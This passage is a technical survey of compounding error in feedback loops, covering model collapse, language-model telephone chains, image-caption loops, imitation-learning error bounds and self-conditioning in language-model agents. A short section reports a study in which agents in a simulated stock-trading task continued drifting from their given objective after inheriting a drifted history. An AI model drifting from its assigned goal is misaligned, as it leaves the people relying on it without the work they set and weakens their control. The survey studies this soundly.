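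Researchers still describe the danger very differently. In an updated version of their review, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call collapse a hypothetical scenario. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, write that systems trained on recursively generated data "inevitably lose diversity". "Inevitably" seems too strong, given a proof by Bertrand and colleagues, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite, that retraining converges if generated data make up a small enough part of the training set. The main open questions are how much generated text gets into real training sets and how much of the original data developers keep.

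### Chains of language models

A loop can shift its inputs even if nobody retrains anything. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a human-written text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then gave the output to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 steps. They ran 1,800 of these chains, using three instructions, six models, 20 starting texts and five runs of each combination. At each step, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

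In most cases, the distribution of these properties kept moving away from where it was after the first step. Difficulty, for example, was about the same after one pass but changed greatly over a whole chain. Texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B.

To find out where a chain was heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line,

final value = I + s · initial value,

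which has the same form as the price example. If s lies between −1 and 1, further chains of the same length bring the property closer to I/(1 − s), whatever the starting text. They call this point an attractor and define its strength as 1 − s. The fitted line had an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Attraction was strongest when the model had to continue the text and weakest when it had to rephrase it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and it quickly fell to nearly zero.

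A straight line can have only one attractor, which is sometimes too simple. For the two Llama models, the positivity of the texts split into two groups, so the end point probably depends on the start or on chance. All six models are now old, and fine-tuning moved some of the attractors, so the positions probably don't apply to current models.

### Loops between images and text

Hintze and colleagues connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images, and used each description as the prompt for the next image. They chose 100 very different starting prompts and ran each for 100 rounds at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how random its descriptions are. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room.

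The descriptions quickly moved away from the starting prompts, reaching a cosine distance of about 0.85, where 0 means the same direction in the embedding space and 1 means unrelated. After about 20 rounds, the change between consecutive rounds levelled off at about 0.13 at low temperatures and 0.22 at high ones. So the loops kept varying, but around a few familiar themes, such as lighthouses, cathedrals and palatial rooms.

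Hintze and colleagues count 12 of these themes, but the number is unreliable because their clustering method found about 15 to 20 clusters at most single temperatures and only 12 in all 700 runs together. If the clusters were real and distinct, the combined data should contain at least as many as any part of it. Some of the 12 are also very broad, such as sports and action imagery. The end-point images are better evidence, because unrelated prompts visibly lead to the same motifs.

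The team then tested all 16 pairings of four image generators with four describing models, running each pairing 40 times. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the description changed from round to round, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%. A description leaves out most of an image, and the describing model determines which details are kept.

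*Learning How To Ask* (2024) gives a related explanation. An image always contains details that its prompt didn't mention, and when the next description includes some of them, they become requirements for the next image. In one loop that began with the words "a happy day", the images changed from a wedding photoshoot to a walk in a garden, though each fitted the original words. A loop that began with an image stayed much closer to its start, because the image already specified most of the details.

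*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) compared consecutive images in such loops and found similarities generally above 0.75 from the second round on, whether the loop began with a text or a photograph. The paper treats this as convergence and uses a single round in its large experiments. But small changes in each round can add up, so high similarity between consecutive images doesn't show that the loop has converged.

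### A model in conversation with itself

In its May 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a similar effect. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies were soon discussing consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average.

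Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training. The free conversations alone are limited evidence for an attractor, because they all began from similar open-ended prompts. The safety tests are more informative because the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of interactions still reached the same state within 50 turns.

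The length of the loop also matters. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual themes appeared. Unlike a step in the telephone game, each turn adds to a history that both copies keep receiving, so an early theme remains part of the input. Errors in an agent's context can persist in the same way.

### What a single pass misses

In the price example, an estimate of 0 produces a price of 1 whether ε is 0.5 or 1.2, so an engineer can't tell from one deployment whether the loop damps or amplifies a shift. The engineer has to deploy two different estimates and compare the resulting prices. The loop damps the difference if the prices differ by less than the estimates did, and amplifies it if they differ by more. With fixed generative models, the equivalent test is to start chains from different inputs and check whether they move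 closer together.

A loop that damps differences can still move inputs away from the test distribution. The image loops damp the differences between their starting prompts, so they end up on similar motifs, far from most of those prompts. A module in such a loop mostly receives inputs from near the attractor, so its error rate there matters more than its error rate on the first input. The ranking of models can also change as the loop repeats. Perez and colleagues found that when models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

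Amplification can be hard to detect afterwards, because real quantities have limits. If the price in the example with ε = 1.2 can't rise above 10, the estimate reaches 10 at the seventh retraining and stays there. An engineer who first checks the system at that point will find a stable model with no error.

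## How fast do errors compound when a learned policy acts on its own results?

An agent's loop needs only one module, a policy that maps the current state to an action. Each action changes the next state, so an early mistake can lead the policy into situations its training data never covered. The chains of language models and image generators show that such loops drift, but not how fast total error grows with the number of steps. Researchers in imitation learning have proved growth rates ranging from linear to exponential, depending on the assumptions.

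### Behaviour cloning and the first mistake

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver or another program. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, engineers record the states the expert visited and the actions it took, then train the policy to predict the action from the state. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recorded states are there. Once the learned policy is driving, its own steering determines which states it reaches. The test distribution P consists of states that the expert reaches, and the induced distribution Q consists of states that the policy reaches.

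Let H be the horizon, the number of steps in a trajectory, and suppose that a step costs at most 1. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, which is the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved that

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ H² · ε.

For a deterministic expert, the proof considers the policy's first mistake. Until then, the policy is in exactly the states the expert would have reached, so the measured error rate still applies. The probability of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is Hε. The test doesn't measure what the policy does after a mistake, so the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at every step, which adds up to at most H. Multiplying Hε by H gives the bound.

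With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the upper bound on cost is 100. If mistakes are independent and the policy never recovers from the first one, step t costs 1 with probability 1 − 0.99^t, and the expected total is about 37. If the policy instead repairs every mistake immediately, the expected total is 100 × 0.01 = 1. A test error rate of 0.01 is compatible with either total. The quadratic growth is easier to see at an error rate of 0.0001, where the expected cost without recovery is about 0.5 over 100 steps and 2 over 200.

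Nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. Suppose an expert drives on a road beside a ditch and never enters the ditch, so the data don't show how to leave it. The learned policy occasionally steers into the ditch and then keeps driving straight ahead, although a single turn would bring it back. Its measured error rate remains ε, because the test contains no ditch states, but its expected cost grows like εH²/2 as long as Hε is small. This is called compounding error, because the total grows faster with the horizon than the error rate on the test distribution would imply. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell with proving that the bound is tight, using systems of only three states.

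### DAgger and recoverability

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the DAgger method, short for "dataset aggregation", in 2011. Engineers train a policy on the expert's data and let it act. They then ask the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, add these answers to the data, and retrain. After a few rounds, the dataset contains ditch states labeled with the instruction to turn. Data gathered in states that the policy itself reaches are called on-policy data.

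If the policy has an error rate of ε′ on its own states, it makes Hε′ mistakes on average, with no shift left to account for. How much they cost depends on the environment. Write V(x, a) for the expected future reward when the policy takes action a in state x and the expert makes all later decisions. The recoverability parameter is

μ = maximum over x and a of V(x, expert's action) − V(x, a),

which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's total extra cost is the sum of these one-step losses over the states it visits, so it is at most μHε′.

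If the expert can leave the ditch in one step, μ is about 1, and an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds about 1 to the total loss. If there is a cliff instead of a ditch, μ can be close to H, and the guarantee is quadratic in H again. On-policy data teach a policy how the expert recovers, which doesn't help where the expert can't recover either. DAgger also needs an expert to label new states during training, which is expensive or impossible in many applications.

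### What the log loss changes

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead study how much worse than the expert the policy still performs after training on n expert trajectories with the log loss. This loss, which is also used to train language models, is the sum over all recorded steps of the negative log of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action.

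The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss is also the one that makes the recorded trajectories most likely as wholes. Standard results on maximum likelihood then imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

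D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and the expert's distributions over trajectories. It is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, where p and q are their probabilities under the two policies. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most 4R · D², where R is the largest total reward of a trajectory. Together, these results give

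extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound is linear in the horizon. If the total reward for the whole task is at most 1, the bound does not include the horizon.

A simpler case shows how the extra factor of H disappears. Suppose the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic, and the expert is one of the candidates. Training can then find a candidate that agrees with the expert at every recorded step. A candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction p of trajectories still matches it in all n recorded trajectories with probability (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 recorded trajectories, the probability that any candidate with p above 1% matches the expert in all of them is below 5%. The chosen policy therefore very probably departs from the expert in at most 1% of trajectories, however long they are. Even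 if it never recovers after departing, the expected cost is at most 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 1,000.

The older analysis converts this result into an error rate per step and then back again. A policy that goes wrong in 1% of trajectories might be wrong at every step of them, so its error rate per step could also be 1%. The first-mistake argument then adds a factor of H, because errors at that rate could instead be spread over many trajectories and ruin each one. Each worst case is possible, but a single policy can't have its errors both concentrated in a few trajectories and spread over many.

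The linear bound depends on three assumptions. The first is realizability, which means that the expert is among the policies that training can choose.

It also requires parameter sharing, meaning that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does when it writes text. Suppose training chooses among ten rules. If the same rule is used at every step, log|Π| is log 10. If each step has its own rule, as in a chain of different modules, there are 10^H combinations, so log|Π| is H · log 10 and the bound is quadratic again.

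Finally, the expert must be deterministic. When the expert acts at random, one disagreement doesn't rule out a policy, so the learner has to estimate probabilities, and its error shrinks only as 1/√n. The main term of the bound becomes √(σ² · log|Π| / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. Since σ is at most R, the lost reward can grow like H/√n when every step earns a reward. Keeping the total loss constant then requires the number of demonstrations to grow with the square of the horizon, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. If no single action can raise or lower the expert's expected reward by more than a constant, σ² grows only in proportion to H, and so does the number of demonstrations needed.

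Foster and colleagues construct an example with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method falls short of the expert by at least order H/n, even if μ is 1 and the learner can query the expert. So no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on behaviour cloning with log loss for every set of policies. DAgger can still do much better than behaviour cloning in particular cases. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the second step offers an easy way to correct a wrong first action. DAgger only needs to learn the correction, while behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern.

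Foster and colleagues trained policies at horizons from 50 to 500 on Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total was about 1 at every horizon. The learned policy's shortfall relative to the expert didn't grow with the horizon on Walker2d, and it shrank slightly on Beamrider. The learned policy had the same architecture as the expert, so it was able to represent the expert's policy exactly, a condition called realizability.

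In a third task, a small transformer had to close brackets in the right order, and the shortfall did grow with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer sequences need a more complex policy, and they point out that the expert network's weights also grew larger. This is plausible, but weight size is only a rough proxy for how hard a policy is to learn.

### When the model can't represent the expert

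A language model trained on internet text probably can't represent the distribution of that text exactly, and a small model trained to copy a large one has the same problem. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this problem, called misspecification, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

For example, suppose each prompt has one correct text of 100 tokens, and training can produce one of two models. Model A is perfect on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each correct token a probability of only 10%. Model B gives each correct token a probability of 98% on every prompt. The average log loss per text is 0.01 × 100 × ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for A and 100 × (−ln 0.98) ≈ 2.02 for B, so minimizing this loss yields B. But B writes a fully correct text only 13% of the time, compared with 99% for A. Training would also yield B if the texts were a single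 token long, but B would then be right 98% of the time, so the consequences of selecting B get much worse as texts get longer.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure this with an approximation ratio C. Given enough data, the learned model's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is C times that of the best available model. With log-loss training, C can grow in proportion to H, and it can be infinite if some models give almost no probability to actions the expert takes. If the expert's probability for any action is at most W times the model's, a modified version of log-loss training keeps C to roughly H · log W.

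A per-token loss that counted wrong tokens would choose A in the example, because the average share of wrong tokens would be 0.9% for A and 2% for B. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no per-token loss works in every case. Their theorem covers any method that sets the policy for each step using only the expert's behaviour up to that step. For each such method, there is an expert for which C is at least proportional to H, even with unlimited data.

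The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because its construction uses policies that share no parameters between steps, and the best available policy has a squared distance of only 2^−H from the expert. At H = 100 steps, 100 times that distance is still negligible. The separate result for the log loss is more worrying because it also applies when the best model's distance from the expert is large enough to matter.

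In principle, a learner can avoid the amplification by using the ρ-estimator, which keeps C constant at any horizon. This method compares policies on whole trajectories, with a bounded score that prevents a few very unlikely trajectories from dominating the result. However, it has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models.

The difficulty seems fundamental. Rohatgi and colleagues study simplified language models that choose each token using a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the growth of C to e^((log H)^(1−c)) for a constant c above 0, which is slower than any power of H. A more modest improvement is possible when there are only two tokens. An efficient algorithm can then achieve a C of about H/K for any constant K, with more computation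 for larger K.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The log-loss results rely on the policy often choosing exactly the same action as the expert. A policy that outputs tokens can do this, but a predicted steering angle will almost never match the expert's to the last decimal place. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner can approximate a continuous function to within 1/n from n examples and still be wrong everywhere if only exact matches count. With continuous actions, performance therefore depends on whether small deviations grow or shrink as the policy acts.

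Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems in which disturbances die out quickly. If an action changes by an amount d, the state t steps later changes by at most C · ρ^t · d, where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. One might expect small imitation errors to die out too. But Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such systems in which, for every learning method of a certain kind, at least one system produces an extra cost of at least a constant times

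min(1.05^H · ε_n, cap).

Here ε_n is the error a learner can achieve on the expert's states with n demonstrations. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. The cap is lower if the policy is allowed to react more sharply to changes in the state.

The theorem has precise conditions:

- The system is stable both without any control and under the expert's control.
- The system and the expert are deterministic and smooth.
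- The learner sees only the expert's demonstrations, doesn't know how the system works and can't experiment with it.
- The learned policy depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state.

Within these limits the training method makes no difference, so offline reinforcement learning fails too, even if it knows the costs.

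The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, and near the target the demonstrations never include a deviation in the first one. If a policy copies the demonstrated responses to the second coordinate, its response to the first still depends on one free number, a. With the construction's parameter set to 0.4, each step multiplies a deviation in the first coordinate by 1.4 + a in one system and by −0.9 + a in the other. The deviation shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1. Since the two multipliers are always 2.3 apart, no value of a makes the deviation shrink in both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15, so the deviation grows by 15% per step in either system.

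Each expert knows its own system and uses a = −1.4 or a = 0.9, which removes the deviation immediately. In the wrong system, the same response multiplies the deviation by −2.3 or 2.3. Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems settle by themselves. But the first system settles only because its two coordinates influence each other, and the demonstrated actions cancel part of that influence. The policy copies those actions and so removes what kept the system stable, without learning how the expert compensates for it.

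The initial deviation comes from ordinary learning error. In some runs, the expert's first action follows a complicated function that the learner can only approximate, and the error moves the state off the demonstrated path.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. As training continued, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell but it performed worse when run, so an engineer who checked only the held-out error would have thought it was improving. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy they tested, because random disturbances died out, while the learned policies' responses kept disturbances going.

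Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system isn't stable without control, the cost can grow like 2^H · ε_n, up to a cap, for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations. This holds even if the policy has memory or changes abruptly, but it requires the number of state dimensions to grow at least as fast as log H.

These theorems show that difficult systems exist, but not that they are common. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and Foster and colleagues found no growth there up to 500 steps.

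### Ways to avoid exponential growth

In action chunking, a common technique in robotics, a policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. If the system is stable by itself, existing deviations shrink during the chunk. Suppose that choosing a new chunk can triple a deviation, and that the deviation then shrinks by 10% at each step. Over a chunk of 11 steps, it is multiplied by 3 × 0.9^11 ≈ 0.94, so it shrinks overall.

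Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a general version. With long enough chunks, the total squared deviation is at most a constant times the policy's error on the expert's states, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that predicts many actions but chooses again after each step. In a simulated tool-hanging task, robot policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded much more often when they carried out slightly longer chunks.

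Chunking fails if the system is unstable by itself, because deviations then grow while the policy carries out a chunk without new observations. Zhang and colleagues note that robot arms are often stable because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm close to its commanded position.

Diffusion policies may offer another way to limit how errors compound. They generate an action by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, so the randomness of their actions can depend on the state. Suppose a deviation x will become either 1.5x or −1.5x at the next step, and the policy has no information about which. Any fixed proportional response lets the deviation grow by at least 50% per step in one of the two cases. A policy that adds 1.5x or −1.5x with equal probability removes the deviation half the time and triples it otherwise. If the deviation starts at 0.001 and values above 1 count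 as 1, its expected value never exceeds about 0.011, because the deviation has usually disappeared before it gets large.

This shows what state-dependent randomness can do, but not that training on demonstrations will produce a policy that uses it. In simulations that Simchowitz and colleagues describe as preliminary evidence, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary behaviour cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. They also prove that for a broad class of random policies with smooth average actions, the error when the policy acts either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with additional data than the error on the expert's states.

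The remaining option is to change the data. If the expert's states are spread out enough around the usual path, the demonstrations show how the expert responds to deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning then does worse than the expert by at most order H times its error on the expert's states, plus a term for poorly covered states. They assume that the expert stabilises the system, but not that the system is stable by itself.

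Experts tend to stay close to one path, so engineers may have to create this spread. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the actions the expert carries out but record the actions the expert intended. In the two-system example, the noise would push the first coordinate away from zero, and the expert's response would show which system it was. Some demonstrations must be noise-free, because noise shifts the average path slightly, and a policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can have an error that remains however well it fits them.

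Unlike DAgger, this method collects data only once, without running the learned policy during training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, it did about as well as more complicated methods that query the expert repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues report that DAgger sometimes did worse on Humanoid, a harder simulated task, because a poor policy led it into unhelpful states. But their plot of this comparison omits error bars.

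### How the results fit together

The table gives the extra cost, assuming each step costs at most 1, except where it lists another measure. It leaves out constants and the logarithm of the number of policies.

| Setting | Main assumptions | Growth with horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, error rate ε on the expert's states | No limit on the harm after a mistake | At most H²ε |
| DAgger, error rate ε′ on the policy's own states | One mistake costs at most μ if the expert takes over | At most μHε′ |
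| Log loss, n demonstrations | Deterministic expert, realizability, shared parameters | At most H/n |
| Log loss, n demonstrations | As above, but separate parameters for each step | At most H²/n |
| Log loss, n demonstrations | Random expert, realizability, shared parameters | At most H/√n in the main term |
| Any objective for each token | Expert outside the model class, separate parameters for each step | Squared distance can be H times the best available |
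| Continuous actions, simple policy | Stable but unknown system, demonstrations only | Can reach 1.05^H · ε_n, up to a cap |
| Continuous actions, any policy | Unstable and unknown system, demonstrations only | Can reach 2^H · ε_n, up to a cap |
| Continuous actions, long enough chunks | System stable without control | Total squared deviation at most a constant times the error on the expert's states |
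| Continuous actions, spread-out demonstrations | Expert stabilises the system, smooth policies | At most H times the error on the expert's states, plus a term for gaps |

The quadratic and linear results for behaviour cloning are compatible because the quadratic result assumes a given error rate per step, while the linear result assumes a given number of demonstrations. The exponential results don't contradict the quadratic bound. With continuous actions, a policy almost never matches the expert exactly, so its error rate in the sense of that bound is 1. The bound then allows a total loss of H², which is more than the maximum possible loss over H steps.

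Text consists of discrete tokens and transformers share parameters, so the log-loss results are the most relevant to language models. Developers have also applied DAgger's idea to these models in on-policy distillation. A student model writes a text, and a teacher model, usually larger, calculates the probability it would have given each token after the student's preceding words. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This avoids much of DAgger's labelling work, because the teacher can label every token automatically.

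The theory supports this practice only in part. The results of Foster and colleagues suggest that a student able to represent the teacher exactly wouldn't generally need on-policy data to limit how fast errors grow with length. A smaller student usually can't represent the teacher exactly, and Rohatgi and colleagues give distillation as an example of this problem, called misspecification. But their lower bound also covers some methods that use on-policy data, so such data don't guarantee that a student avoids linear amplification. The teacher is also a learned module, and a student's faulty text may differ from anything in the teacher's training data, so the teacher's advice could be least reliable just after the student has made a mistake.

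## Do language-model agents err more once their own errors are in the context?

The input to a language-model agent includes its own earlier outputs. If an agent adds up expenses over a long conversation and gets one total wrong, the wrong total stays in the context for every later answer. Tests that start each example from a clean context don't cover such inputs. In self-conditioning, a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors. This is a composition-induced shift in which the model itself creates the unfamiliar input.

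Two other effects can be mistaken for a model erring more because its own errors are in the context. A wrong total can propagate, making later totals wrong even though the model adds correctly. Models also tend to get worse as their context grows, whatever it contains. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can process at once, and complain that researchers often treat the two as one property. Long tasks usually produce long contexts, so to isolate the effect of errors, an experimenter has to vary them while holding the context length fixed.

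### A running total with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task for this purpose. They gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they gave it one word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to the running total and report the result. The task provides both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to carry out the steps.

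Task accuracy is the share of runs without a mistake so far, while turn accuracy checks each answer only against the one before it. Suppose the true total is 57 but the model has reported 50. If the next word is worth −64, an answer of −14 counts as a correct turn. Turn accuracy therefore leaves out error propagation and measures whether the model handles its actual input correctly.

The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without written reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made one within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

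The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, accuracy fell slowly. Accuracy fell steeply only on the full task, which combines lookup with a running total, so separate tests of lookup and addition would have been poor predictors of this decline.

### Editing the history

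Turn accuracy fell during the experiment, whereas in the independent-steps model it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the language model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy falls between the first turn and turn 100 even when every earlier answer is correct, the cause is the length of the context. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the cause is the errors, because the length is the same.

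Both effects appeared. With a clean history, larger models did better at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Scale had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. An engineer who tested one of these models only on clean histories would measure an error rate near zero and could not tell from it how often the model errs after a few mistakes.

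By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their developers had used reinforcement learning to train them to write out reasoning before they answer. Ordinary Gemma3 models still got worse as errors increased, even when asked to reason step by step. That test was less clean, because the team had to generate the reasoning in the history with a program.

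Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the thinking models' resistance. First, reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken a tendency that models learn from predicting text. A model trained to predict text learns that a transcript full of errors probably continues with more errors, in the same way that it learns a task from examples in its prompt. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make the model think about each new turn more independently. In the reasoning the team inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

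That last observation is hard to reconcile with the scoring. A model that ignores the previous total has to add up all the numbers again and would then report the true total, which counts as an error under turn accuracy whenever the previous answer in the history is wrong. Perhaps the models did use the previous total without saying so. If the team instead scored this experiment against the true total, part of the decline in the other models would be ordinary error propagation.

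### What self-conditioning leaves unexplained

Self-conditioning affects a model only after its first mistake, so it can't explain why Qwen3-32B so often made a mistake within 15 turns. Before the first mistake, the history contains no errors, so the chance of an error-free run depends only on the model's error rate with error-free histories.

Suppose a model errs in 1% of turns while its history is clean and in 5% of turns after its first mistake. Its chance of completing 100 turns without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%, the same as if its error rate had stayed at 1%. But the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5. This increase doesn't matter for a calculation that one mistake ruins, but it matters a lot for agents that can repair one mistake and not several, which are common.

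The paper lists further limits. The task has only one correct plan, whereas a real agent may depart from a given plan and still be right. The number of possible actions is tiny. Success on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long-horizon work, and further training might change the results. The finding about thinking also rests on a single model family from 2025.

### Other experiments with edited histories

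Later studies support parts of this result, but few repeat the experiment. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) comes close to repeating it, but its result for a simple counter was the opposite of the running-sum result. It tests one model family, without thinking, on one synthetic task in French, with 20 runs per condition, and it warns against applying the counter result to arithmetic. Adding 1 is so easy that an unfamiliar context may not matter.

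*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) varied the record of a failed tool call shown to small language models and found that the record often made them more likely to repeat the call. When the error message repeated the text of the call, as many do by default, the model was about twice as likely to make the call again (an increase of 0.71 in log-probability). When the same call had already failed twice, the effect grew by 3.33, roughly a factor of 28. Rewriting the explanation in the error message had almost no effect. These models therefore seem to respond to the presence of the call's text rather than to the information that the call failed, as one would expect from a model that continues patterns.

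Models may give too much weight to any answer in the context, not only to their own errors. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the experimenters took 147 math problems that a small Qwen model had solved correctly and changed only the final answer line in each solution to a wrong answer. The model then followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, even though its own correct steps came right before it. An edited history can therefore lower accuracy by introducing a contradiction, and natural histories may contain fewer of these.

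*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) is better evidence that models treat their own answers as a guide. It studies how a model's answer to one question influences its answers to later ones. The experimenters ended this influence in all 22 models they tested by removing a single direction from each model's internal activations. Consistency is usually desirable, but the influence becomes harmful when the first answer is wrong.

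Goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the objective it was given, can also carry over from earlier drift in the context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a simulated stock-trading environment, where they mostly kept to their objective even under adversarial pressure. But when the models started partway through a task, with a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, many of them continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently, and how well a model obeyed higher-priority instructions did not reliably predict whether it would resist.

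This matters for systems that pass work between models, such as one that uses a cheap model for routine steps and hands the conversation to a stronger model when the work becomes difficult. The stronger model would keep to its goal if tested from the beginning of the task, but in the combined system it receives a history that another model wrote. This effect is broader than self-conditioning because the errors in that history are not the stronger model's own, although they appear where its own actions would be.

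Thinking may also protect a model less when the context is long. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), reasoning models checked their work less often when the experimenters added a long input to the problem. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the reasoning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it helped more when the context was short. The added input contained none of the model's own errors, so this effect is separate from the effect of errors in the context, but it could make a model less likely to catch an earlier mistake.

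### Studies that only observe errors

Outside such experiments, it is hard to tell whether an earlier error caused a later one. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that another team had annotated and looked for agents that kept repeating their mistakes. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning made up about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rephrasing its search and paging through irrelevant results.

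These figures are probably too high as estimates of self-conditioning. An agent that doesn't know how to find a product may fail again for the same reason, whether or not the first failure is in its context. A failed action also often leaves the environment unchanged, so even an agent without memory would repeat it. The percentages also cover only failed runs, and nobody tested whether the agents would have succeeded with edited histories.

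The observational evidence on thinking models is mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate (58.4% compared with 54.1%). These results cover recovery within a single answer. Recovery may be harder for an agent that has already changed a file or sent an email based on an earlier answer.

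Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents over much longer runs, in which each agent manages a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Every model failed in some runs, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule, and the agents rarely recovered. The study found no clear relation between these failures and the point at which the context window became full, which makes it less likely that the agents failed because old text had dropped out of the window. But accuracy can decline long before a window is full, so context length may still have contributed. The finding also doesn't show that earlier errors caused the failures.

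### The "geometric law" of agent failure

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs of nine models on four synthetic tasks. Three tasks give the model a series of instructions, such as updates to account balances or edits to a short string. In the fourth, an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes, using a tool to inspect each node and find the next. Mittal concludes that success follows a "geometric law", which is the independent-steps model with a success rate r for each step. The average r was 0.61. The paper then projects success rates for the typical task lengths of several benchmarks.

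| Steps | Success rate in the paper | 0.61^n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.019 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.0000004 |
| 100 | 0.24 | less than 10^−21 |

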